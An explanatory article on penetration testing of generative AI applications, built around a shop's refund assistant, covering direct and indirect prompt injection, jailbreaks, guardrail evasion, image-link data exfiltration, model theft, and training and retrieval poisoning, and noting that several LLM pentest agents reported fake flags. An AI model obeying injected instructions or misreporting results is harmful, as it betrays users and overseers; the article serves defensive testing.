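# Penetration testing suites for generative AI systems

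## What is a penetration test, and what is there to test in a generative AI system?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Companies and governments commission these tests on their networks, websites and payment systems, sometimes because an industry standard or a law requires it. Generative AI systems, which are built around a model that produces text, images or code on request, are a newer target. A penetration testing suite for these systems is a set of tools and procedures that testers use together, with results in a common format.

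The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines penetration testing as a way of gaining assurance in a system by trying to breach some or all of its security, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" (*CHECK penetration testing*). The standard American handbook is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115. Scarfone and colleagues add that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give an intruder more access than any single weakness would. A test can also show how skilled an attacker would have to be and whether the defenders notice.

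### From agreement to report

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and say that other divisions would work as well. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), a framework written by working testers, has seven phases in much the same order: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting.

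Before a test begins, the client and testers agree on its terms. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* distinguishes what the testers may attack (the scope) from how they may attack it (the rules of engagement). The agreement needs a start date, an end date and a list of targets, and the testers must verify that the client owns those targets. The client cannot give permission on behalf of its suppliers. If a cloud company hosts part of the system, that company must also agree, since its machines may hold other customers' data. The British government's guidance *Penetration testing* likewise tells public bodies to establish whether they have a supplier's permission to examine its system. Supplier permission is a common issue with generative AI, because businesses often rent the models they build on.

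PTES also warns against pricing a test solely by the number of network addresses. A firm that charges $100,000 to test a hundred addresses cannot test one business-critical application for $1,000, even if the application sits at a single address. The same applies to an AI assistant, which has a great deal to test behind one address.

Reconnaissance comes next. In a network test, the testers look up host names, collect employees' names from public pages, scan for open ports and note which programs respond and their versions. They then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Scanners do the comparison quickly; people are much slower but catch new or obscure flaws that scanners miss. Between gathering the information and comparing it, PTES puts threat modelling, in which the testers work out which adversary to imitate and what that adversary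 would want. Microsoft's AI red team instead starts by asking what harm could follow in the real world, then works backwards to the routes by which an attacker might cause it, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

In the attack phase, testers try to exploit each suspected weakness, and a successful exploit verifies it. A single success often falls short of full control. It may yield only a little more access or information, which the testers use to return to discovery and repeat the cycle. PTES uses the term "post-exploitation" for determining which data an intruder could read or alter with the access gained, and which other systems they could reach. All this can damage the target or knock it out of service. Scarfone and colleagues say that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it.

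Reporting happens alongside the other phases, through logs and periodic updates, and ends with a document that describes the vulnerabilities, rates their risk and recommends fixes. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual price of a comprehensive test at $2,500 to $50,000. It also reports that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week, so the findings describe the system only at that time and go out of date. Scarfone and colleagues thought one test a year might be enough, given regular scanning in between.

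### Scans, and three kinds of testing tool

A vulnerability scanner automates part of the discovery phase. It identifies the software on a machine, checks it against a database of known flaws and lists the matches. A match means that a flaw may be present, but only an attack proves it. Scanners raise many false alarms, and their risk ratings don't account for how a machine is used. For example, a scanner may rate a file server as a moderate risk because it doesn't encrypt passwords, even though the server is open to the public and uses none.

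Scanners also understate risk. Several flaws that a scanner rates as low may add up to a serious hole, so an owner who reads the ratings one by one will feel safer than he should. This is probably the more important failing for generative AI. In one operation described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the Microsoft team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a system's internal functions. The testers then planted instructions in content that the model would read, which led it to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tool that checked each step separately might have reported little, because the vulnerability lay in how the steps combined.

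Developers of ordinary software sort their security testing tools by vantage point. Static application security testing (SAST) analyses source code without running it. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) attacks the running application from outside by sending requests and examining the responses. Interactive application security testing (IAST) observes the application from inside while it runs, so it can connect a suspicious request to the code that handled it.

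The vantage points correspond roughly to how much the testers know at the start. Peng and colleagues call testers white-box if they have the source code and architecture documents, black-box if they have only the interfaces the system exposes, and grey-box if they know something in between, often to imitate an insider with legitimate access. SAST is white-box work and DAST is close to black-box work. All of these tools remain useful on an AI application, but SAST cannot determine how the model will behave, because source code shows which functions the model can call but not which ones it will call in response to a stranger's message.

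### The parts of a generative AI application

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that reads customers' tickets and the shop's help pages, looks up orders, sends e-mails and issues refunds. Refunds of up to £50 go through at once, and larger ones wait for a member of staff.

A customer tells a shop's AI assistant that a parcel arrived broken. The application fetches the ticket's history and the help page on damaged goods, a step called retrieval. It combines these with the operator's standing instructions, which set out the assistant's role and the shop's refund policy, and passes everything to the model as one input. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a function. If the call is for the order record, ordinary code fetches the record, adds it to the input and runs the model again. After a few rounds, the application has issued a refund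 and e-mailed the customer. Guardrails, which are filters or checks around the model, may inspect the incoming message, the outgoing reply and the tool calls in between. The assistant is an agent because the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

| Part | In the shop's assistant | Who can change it or write into it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that the shop rents | The company that trains and hosts it |
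| Operator's instructions | Role, tone, refund policy | The shop's developers |
| Retrieval | Tickets and help pages | Anyone who opens a ticket; staff who edit help pages |
| Tools | Order look-up, e-mail, refunds | Developers write the functions; the model fills in the details of each call |
| Guardrails | Checks on messages, replies and refunds | The shop, or the model's provider |
| Ordinary software and infrastructure | Website, log-in, order database, payment service, cloud account | The shop's engineers and its suppliers |

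A tester will look hardest at the last column. Text from strangers reaches the model in the same stream as the shop's own instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that language models often struggle to tell the two apart. In their example, a scammer sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions to a user whose assistant summarises e-mail. The assistant follows the instructions and includes a malicious link in its summary. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions where the assistant will read them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the chat. An attacker could try either attack on the shop by opening a ticket or a chat window.

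The starting point can vary, as in network tests, where Scarfone and colleagues distinguish outsider from insider scenarios. An outsider test of the assistant would begin with a customer's account and no inside knowledge. An insider test might begin with the login of a support employee, who can edit the help pages that the model retrieves.

The attack also depends on where the shop enforces its rules. If the £50 limit is only in the operator's instructions, an attacker has to persuade the model to ignore it. If the payment code enforces the limit, persuading the model isn't enough, and the attacker needs an error in the code. Testing the rented model alone would not show where the limit is enforced.

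A penetration test of a generative AI system should treat the whole application as the target, not only the model. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some were models, typically hosted at a cloud address, and others were systems that build models into assistants and other products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks developed on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the filters, databases and cloud resources around a model will probably miss weaknesses that an adversary would use. The harm an attack could do also depends on the product, since the same model might help with short stories in one and summarise patients' records in another. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) takes the same view from a security perspective. Most AI systems consist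 of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and attackers target the weakest link, whichever layer it is in.

Testing a bare model is still useful. The company that trains the model has no single application to attack, and a flaw it finds in the model may affect every customer who builds on it.

### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which makes results for different models comparable. It can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking for this reason, and give the example of a model they turned into an automated telephone scammer. They jailbroke the model, meaning they found an input that got it to do what its training should have made it refuse, and then connected it to speech software. They were exploring what such a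 scam would look like, which they could not have learned from a dataset of known bad requests.

A benchmark produces a score, whereas a penetration test produces a demonstrated way to cause specific damage, with advice on how to block it. Automated suites fall between the two, because a tool that sends a stored collection of attacks and reports the percentage that succeed is very close to a benchmark, whatever it is called.

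"AI red teaming" is a looser term than "penetration testing". NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as structured testing that looks for weak points in an AI system, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. The definition requires neither an agreed scope nor an exploit. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used a broader definition that counted harmful or discriminatory outputs as flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reproduces that definition. Under it, a shop's AI assistant insulting a customer would be a finding, but in a penetration test this would normally count for little unless the scope included it. Microsoft's team goes further and imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

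No one enforces the boundary between penetration testing and red teaming. PTES treats a full red-team engagement as the most intense form of penetration test, while Bullwinkel and colleagues use "AI red teaming" for a range of practice, from security assessments that include penetration testing to evaluations of the generative features alone. Some evidence suggests that the AI and cybersecurity communities do work differently. Sinha and colleagues draw on a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in cybersecurity. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement, scanning or vulnerability-analysis stage. Commercial practice may be less lopsided, because the review counts only what researchers chose to report, and researchers writing about a new attack have little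 reason to describe a contract. Sinha and colleagues argue from this gap that the two fields should merge, which others dispute.

The shop's owner can therefore learn little about a report's contents from its label. The owner would do better to ask whether the testers attacked the whole assistant or only its model, and whether they followed any attack through to an actual refund or a leaked order.

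### Language models as testers

"AI penetration testing" can also mean using language models to attack ordinary software, a separate subject with a fast-growing literature. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 81 papers on such agents, including 2 from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from 2026 up to June. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source frameworks and 2 general coding agents on the same set of challenges, each solved by retrieving a secret string called a "flag". Eight of the 13 frameworks reported a flag that was not real on at least one challenge. Switching the underlying model to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, both since overtaken by newer models, did not eliminate the problem. The two subjects overlap when testers use one model to attack another, but using an agent to break into web servers does not in itself test an AI system.

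### What "collaborative" can mean

The phrase "collaborative penetration testing suite" comes from a 2025 paper by Petar Radanliev of Oxford. Others in the field use "collaborative" for quite different arrangements.

It can refer to disciplines. OWASP, a software security non-profit, wrote its guide to red teaming generative AI for data scientists, security staff, ethicists and lawyers because it holds that the work needs all of them. Sinha and colleagues want a narrower mix of security testers and AI specialists on one team. In the shop's case, a security tester would know how to attack the log-in and the payment service but might need help to judge why the model followed an instruction in a ticket.

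It can refer to organisations, as in NIST's glossary entry, which mentions the developers of AI. A thorough test of the shop's assistant could involve the shop, an outside testing firm, the company that hosts the model and perhaps the payment provider, each with its own systems to protect and its own permission to give.

The term can also refer to people working with automated tools. Microsoft's team found that fully manual testing had become impractical as the number of products grew, so it built PyRIT, an open-source Python framework, to test more widely. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe PyRIT as an aid to human judgement and creativity, and insist that the human part of the work remains crucial.

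## How does testing a generative model differ from testing ordinary software?

A tester with years of experience testing websites and payment systems will recognise most of the shop's support assistant. The unfamiliar part is the model, which changes both how the tester carries out an attack and what counts as a result.

### Results that vary between runs

Ordinary software usually gives the same answer to the same request. If the shop's website rejects a malformed order number today, it will reject it tomorrow, so the tester only needs to try it once. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most applications choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates. As a result, the model can refuse a refund request on one run and grant the same request on the next.

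One failed attack therefore proves little. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail a single trial 95% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends running each attack several times and reporting how often it worked, not a single pass or fail. It also warns against dismissing a rare outcome if the damage would be severe. The shop could tolerate wrongly paying a £50 refund once in a thousand attempts, but not leaking its customer database even once.

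Automated tools usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that this figure describes only one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest repeating the whole exercise and using the typical value as a rough benchmark.

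A model that refuses a request in the first message may comply by the tenth, after a series of small steps, so OWASP wants testers to try single messages and long conversations separately. It also wants them to check that each control works in normal use before any attack. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

### Instructions and data in the same text

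SQL injection is a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. A website keeps its records in a database and queries them in a language called SQL. If a developer builds each query by pasting the visitor's input into a prewritten command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database always treats that text as a value.

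Prompt injection and SQL injection both cause an attacker's data to be treated as an instruction. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. He points out that a database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query relies on that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so developers have no equivalent barrier. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

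Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, marking outside content as data, or running a detector over incoming text. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

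David C would prefer security staff to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a component with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

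This changes what the tester is trying to find out. When a tester finds an SQL injection flaw, the developers parameterise the query and the tester confirms that the fix works. With the shop's assistant, the tester should expect to get some instruction past the model eventually, and will learn more by examining what the model could then do. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

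OWASP therefore recommends testing those tools without the model. The tester writes a tool call by hand and sends it straight to the code that is supposed to check it. For the shop, the call might request a £500 refund without staff approval. The result shows whether the payment code enforces the £50 limit or relies on the model to enforce it.

A similar check applies to what the assistant can read. David C approves of a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the assistant could look up only the orders of the customer whose ticket it was reading. A tester can open a ticket from one account, ask for another customer's order and see whether the assistant returns it.

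The tester can also find out whether anyone at the shop is watching for attacks. Attackers usually need several tries to get the wording right, and David C suggests that failed tool calls may reveal them early. He sees the problem as urgent because he fears that generative AI will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

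### Inputs without a fixed format

Most input fields on a website have an expected format. In the order-number box, a tester can try letters, negative numbers, quotation marks and very long strings, and cover nearly all the kinds of input that might break it. But the assistant accepts anything a customer can write. In training slides on AI security, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) describes this as a shift from structured features to "high-dimensional raw data".

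The choice of language alone can alter a result. Srivastava and colleagues describe JailBench, a set of Chinese test prompts that exposed weaknesses English-centred sets had missed. They also cite a study in which invisible characters, look-alike letters and similar tricks got past some widely used guardrails in up to 100% of attempts. A person might notice nothing odd about the altered text.

The space of possible inputs is so large that testers can only sample from it. OWASP's procedure starts with a collection of known attacks, which the testers adapt to the application. They then apply transforms, such as synonyms, different formatting or an encoding, in case a filter recognises the original. Adapting the attacks takes imagination, because a general-purpose collection is unlikely to include a test for every failure that matters to a particular application. For example, it probably won't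 test whether a car dealer's chatbot quotes a price, which may be a bad failure. Srivastava and colleagues likewise argue that prompts unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate for a bank's chatbot, and that comparing two different applications on that rate alone is unfair to both.

The shop's tester has to send attacks through tickets, help pages and tool results as well as the chat window. OWASP asks testers to settle in advance which parts they will cover, how deeply and with how many attacks. The report lists anything left untested as a finding. If none of 500 attacks worked, that result covers only those 500, so the shop owner needs to know which routes they took.

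### Failures with no faulty line of code

When an ordinary website leaks orders, an engineer can usually find the mistake, such as an unchecked input or an overly broad permission. Carnegie Mellon's slides contrast such software, which follows explicit logic and programmed rules, with statistical models that learn from data. Nobody wrote a rule telling the assistant to obey a stranger's ticket, so an engineer can't fix the problem by deleting one. Sinha and colleagues add that a failure may originate in particular pieces of training data and appear only in rare situations, which makes it hard to know where to start looking.

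Testers often attack conventional programs without access to the source code, so they have only inputs and outputs to go on, as they do with a generative model. But someone with access could read that code, whereas even a large model's developers may not be able to explain a particular answer.

A tester can at least work out which component failed. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in one of the shop's help pages and no refund follows. The model may have ignored the instruction, or the retrieval step may never have fetched the page, in which case the test didn't measure how the model handles the instruction. To distinguish these cases, OWASP's procedure has the tester add the document through the route that real documents take, confirm that a realistic question retrieves it, and only then check whether the model follows the instruction. Some of the planted documents should rank low in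 the search results, because later steps in the retrieval process can bring up unexpected pages.

Repairs are also less straightforward. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. The shop can't retrain a rented model or change its architecture, so a useful report will often recommend changes to the software around the model.

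### Harm in what the system says

Security specialists traditionally sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means stolen data, altered data and interrupted service. A generative system can cause all three, and what it writes can also be harmful in itself. The shop's assistant might give dangerous advice about a product or promise a discount that doesn't exist.

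How bad a model's reply is depends on the circumstances. OWASP asks who the audience is, whether users could easily find the same dangerous information elsewhere, and whether a price quoted by a chatbot would bind the company. A search pattern can detect a leaked phone number, but it can't detect most bad advice, so the scorer, which decides whether an attack succeeded, has to be a person or another model in those cases.

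The testing team may also need different people. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists when the scope includes psychological and social harm, and chemists or virologists when it includes help with weapons. They also want testers protected from disturbing material and supported afterwards, since the work can resemble content moderation.

Evidence of a flaw in a generative model is occasionally illegal to possess, as with child sexual abuse material. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found guidance on this material in only one.

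The usual security channels may not accept reports of harmful output. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, often exclude it. Longpre and colleagues note that Google's AI bounty programme distinguishes four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and directs complaints about content elsewhere.

### A model that changes after the test

The assistant's behavior can change even when nobody at the shop has touched it, because the company that hosts the rented model may update the model. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a fault once the provider has fixed it. Other online services have this problem too, but here a change to the model can affect every answer the assistant gives.

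*Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, recommends periodic red teaming to catch updates that open new routes of attack or weaken safeguards that used to work. OWASP recommends, at minimum, repeating the tests before each deployment, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions that customers will get. If the shop tested only once a year, which Scarfone and colleagues thought might be enough for ordinary systems, it could end up relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

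Testers need to keep better records for the same reason. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to investigate a report, they need the model's name and version, how the tester reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product), and the tester's location, which can matter for local law. Most of the reporting systems in the survey asked only for the name or left the other details to a free-text box.

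### What carries over

Testers still need conventional security skills. Microsoft's red team found a vulnerability unrelated to the model in an AI video application, which was running an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. The old copy allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on his behalf, often to machines he can't reach himself (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

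Access control still decides who can see what. OWASP has testers query the search index directly, using different customers' credentials, to see whether it returns documents those customers shouldn't have. If the index returns another customer's ticket, it fails the test even if the model doesn't use the ticket, because access control should have prevented its retrieval. Testers should also check deletions, since a ticket the shop has removed from its records might remain in the index or a cache.

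Attackers can also still use injection attacks against other software, now by way of the model. If the shop's web page displays the assistant's replies without sanitising them, an attacker may get the model to write code that runs in another user's browser. This is cross-site scripting, and web developers already know how to prevent it. Parameterised queries also remain necessary. When the assistant looks up an order, the model supplies the order number, and the database function should treat that number as untrusted input.

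Secrets management is much the same for generative models as for ordinary software. OWASP's scope for testing agents includes exposed credentials and poor key handling, as well as logs that an agent could alter or suppress. Putting an access key in the operator's instructions is a bad idea for the same reason as putting a password in a public web page, since the model may repeat the key to anyone who asks the right question.

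An AI application has a longer supply chain than ordinary software, but testers examine it in a familiar way, by checking where each component came from and whether anyone could have swapped it. The components include the model itself and the tools it calls, as well as ordinary libraries. Cattell and colleagues cite published vulnerabilities in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three libraries that much of machine learning depends on.

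OWASP covers conventional penetration testing separately from AI security testing, but it advises people who test agents to combine the two because each finds less on its own. This is professional advice that OWASP doesn't support with measurements, though the FFmpeg case makes it plausible.

### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

In a 2025 position paper written largely at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, and that both work better when their practitioners treat it that way.

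Cybersecurity already has rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, procedures for disclosing flaws and large libraries of tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Extending these to AI should be quicker and cheaper than building replacements. Sinha and colleagues also argue from precedent, since cyber red teaming has adapted to the internet, cloud computing and networked devices, each of which brought new behaviour and new ways to fail.

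They think AI testers have developed some bad habits. One is working hard to jailbreak a model into giving information without checking whether a web search would have found it. Another is chasing small improvements in attack success rate with no particular attacker in mind. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes cyber red teaming as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. A lot of prompt writing doesn't fit that description, and some experts cited in CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* consider it closer to stress testing.

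The evidence that the two fields have diverged comes from the review of 99 AI papers and 69 cybersecurity papers. It also found that none of the AI papers reported exploiting conventional software. Six of the review's seven authors also signed the position paper. That overlap is no reason to doubt the counts, but it means they aren't an independent check on the argument. More importantly, the counts can't show that a mixed team would find more weaknesses, and Sinha and colleagues report no trial in which a mixed team and a specialist team attacked the same system.

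The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI red teaming as part of the testing and evaluation that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. In *AI Red Teaming*, it urges AI evaluators to build on that experience instead of starting from scratch. The SEI had explored the idea earlier, when Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, imagined giving machine-learning flaws entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They concluded that these entries could help researchers who knew about the flaws communicate with the people running the affected systems.

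Cattell and colleagues disagree, at least about what should happen to reports. Their first objection is statistical. People expect a spam filter to miss some e-mails, so a report of one missed e-mail is almost useless, and even thousands may only call for an update to the training data. An easy, repeatable way around the filter is more serious. Some failures are unacceptable even once, while others matter only as a pattern across a very large sample. Conventional vulnerability reports can't express this distinction well, because a model often has no clear line between its "exploited" and normal states.

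Their other main objection is that some harms don't fit the security definition. Suppose an auditor certifies a model as unbiased and somebody later finds that it treats a group the audit didn't cover unfairly. The people affected need to know, even though no attacker has stolen or broken anything. Such reports are also hard to judge, because the complaint may rest on a biased sample, or the vendor may use statistics as an excuse to dismiss a valid one. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a separate disclosure scheme, with an independent panel to settle disputes and fuller documentation of each model's purpose for the panel to judge reports against.

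Existing institutions have already struggled with such cases. When researchers found a way to bypass Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT (the SEI's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities) issued a note about it, but the flaw received no CVE entry.

Others object that security is too narrow a starting point. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should also cover how an organisation governs a system and the assumptions behind its design. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a case for involving the public and paying attention to who holds power over these systems. Penetration testers working on the shop's assistant would not ordinarily consider whether the shop should have replaced its support staff with it.

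Sinha and colleagues reply that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as software, even if the systems themselves may differ in kind. Components that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and a secure system can contain an insecure component if the right controls surround it, so the system has to be tested as a whole. They also argue that other technologies have flaws that can't be patched. Security teams have dealt for years with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix.

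This reply is convincing when there is an attacker. The shop gains nothing by having one team test the model and another test the refund code if neither follows an attack from the model into the code. The reply is much weaker for the unfair model, where there is no attacker to imitate. Sinha and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending outside experts on social harm, but adding experts to the testing team doesn't settle who should receive the report or rule on a dispute. The two sides are partly arguing about different stages of the work, and a shop could sensibly hire a joint team while wanting separate rules for complaints about bias.

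Institutions have begun to move in that direction. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, accepts both security flaws and other kinds of harm. Its lead authors include Avijit Ghosh, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for separate disclosure, and two of its other authors work at CERT. Early in the form, users indicate whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with malicious intent could exploit the flaw. If nobody had yet been harmed, a hidden instruction that triggers refunds would be reported as a vulnerability, and a tendency to treat some customers unfairly would be reported as a hazard.

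## Which vulnerabilities must a suite be able to expose?

A suite finds only the kinds of flaw that its developers wrote tests for. In an application like the shop's assistant, a flaw may lie in the model, the code that passes text to and from it, the retrieval step, the agent's tools and memory, or the infrastructure underneath. For each kind of flaw, the tester needs to know how the attack works, what an attacker would gain and what would count as proof. Proof is often the difficult part, because a language model can invent a convincing password or customer record.

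### The model

A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its provider meant to withhold, by presenting a forbidden request in a form that the model's safety training didn't cover well. The evidence is the reply, and the scorer has to check its content as well as whether the model refused. A model may agree to help and then give vague or wrong instructions, which is a weaker finding than a correct answer.

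Evasion is an older attack on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The attacker alters an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though a person would still understand it the same way. For example, a fraud filter might approve a payment from a stolen card. Many guardrails in generative applications are classifiers, so they have the same weakness. OWASP points out that rewording or encoding a prompt to get it past a detector is essentially an evasion attack on that detector. To prove the flaw, the tester needs two inputs with the same meaning, one that the guardrail blocks and one that it lets through.

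Models can also memorise passages of their training data. An attacker who gets a model to repeat them may obtain personal details, or access keys left in source code. Suppose the shop gives a model extra training on old tickets, and the model later produces a customer's name and phone number. The model may have made these up, so the tester has to find them in the tickets before reporting a leak. A cleaner method is to plant unique, meaningless strings in the data before training. Practical DevSecOps, a security training company, says that if one of these strings appears in the model's output, that is definitive proof of leakage. If none appears, the tester may not have found the right prompt.

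Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily reproducing it. Models tend to predict text they were trained on more confidently than similar text they weren't, and an attacker who can measure that confidence can exploit the difference. This matters when a record's inclusion is sensitive, as with a model trained on the records of an addiction clinic. The tester takes some records that were in the training set and some that weren't, and checks whether the attack can tell them apart. If it labels 60% of the real members as members but also 50% of the others, its advantage over guessing is only ten percentage points. The two groups have to match in date and style, or the attack may only be distinguishing old records from new ones.

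Model inversion infers features of a model's training data from its outputs. With a face-recognition model, an attacker who knows a person's name might adjust an image repeatedly until the model identifies it as that person with high confidence. The tester then compares the result with a real photograph. A vague, average-looking face is little evidence of a leak, since anyone could have guessed it without the model.

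An attacker can steal a model by copying its files or by imitating its behaviour. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes imitation. In an older edition, reproduced by the threat-sharing project MISP, the attacker sends the model many queries, collects the answers and trains a separate model on them. The attacker avoids the cost of developing a model and can practise attacks on the copy without the owner noticing. Testers can demonstrate the vulnerability by reporting how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs and how much the queries cost. Preventing theft of the files is mainly a matter of access control, for which *Critical AI Security Guidelines* suggests additional protection such as encrypting stored models and running them in trusted hardware.

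In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the training data or the training process. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. OWASP recommends comparing a model's answers with the expected ones on a fixed test set, which can detect a lasting change in behaviour. That should catch crude poisoning, but a backdoored model can pass if the test set doesn't contain the trigger. Testers who suspect a particular trigger can run the same inputs with and without it, but otherwise they will probably learn more from records of where the data came from and who could edit it.

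The shop can test its rented model for jailbreaks, but it can't properly test for most of the other attacks without the training data or access to the model's internals. Its suite needs those tests only if the shop trains or fine-tunes a model. For a rented model, it should ask the provider for test results.

### The application around the model

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user typing the instruction. If a customer does this to a shop's assistant, the result matters if he gets something his own account doesn't allow, such as a discount or someone else's order. If he persuades the assistant to write a poem, the operator didn't intend that use, but he gets only a poem, which the shop pays to generate.

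Indirect injection is usually more serious because it lets someone other than the user exploit whatever the assistant can do on the user's behalf. To test for it, the tester plants a harmless instruction with a visible effect, then looks for that effect in the reply and the log of tool calls. The planted instructions shouldn't all be plain text, since OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications extends prompt injection to instructions in images, audio and video, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing vendor Invicti.

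Disclosure of sensitive data often begins when users mistakenly enter personal details or credentials, which the system later exposes to somebody else, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes. At the shop, a tester could create two customer accounts, put a made-up address in one and try to retrieve it through the other. Because the address exists nowhere else, retrieving it would show that the system leaks data between accounts.

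Text hidden from users can also leak, including the operator's instructions, tool descriptions and any policies that the application retrieves. Invicti reports that OWASP rates the severity of such leaks from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker could do next. The shop's published refund policy would not help an attacker, but a list of internal functions would help them plan, and a working password would be a serious breach in itself. The tester should compare the leaked text with the original, since the model may have invented it. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of this text.

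Unsafe output handling occurs when other software uses the model's output without checking it. Besides cross-site scripting, the 2026 list covers terminals, where certain character sequences control the display, and programs that automatically load images or links from a reply. An attacker can exploit automatic loading to steal data by getting the model to write an image address that points to his server and contains private information. The user's software sends him that information when it tries to load the image. A tester can demonstrate the flaw by pointing the address at a server the testing team controls and waiting for the request.

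### Retrieval

OWASP's AI Exchange, the project behind *AI security testing*, divides a penetration test of a retrieval system into five layers. They follow a document's route into the model's answer:

- Ingestion brings the document in, through an upload, a synchronised folder or a web crawl. An attacker may be able to exploit the program that opens PDFs, or make the server fetch an internal address.
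- Indexing splits the document into chunks and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Testers check who can write to the index and whether it still holds deleted documents.
- Retrieval finds the chunks closest to the user's question. Testers check permissions, and whether an attacker can push a document up the ranking.
- Augmentation inserts the chunks into the prompt. Testers look at how the application labels them and separates them from the operator's instructions.
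- Generation produces the answer, where testers look for leaks, successful injections and output that could harm other software.

To poison the retrieval system, an attacker adds or edits a document that the application will later fetch. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* notes that the attacker may write it so that common queries retrieve it, and that it may contain false information as well as instructions. A help page with the wrong returns address could divert customers' parcels without any prompt injection. OWASP wants testers to plant documents using only the access a real attacker would have, such as the ability to comment on a ticket, and to measure how far the answers change. It also suggests forging a document's author, source or date to see whether the system trusts it more than it should.

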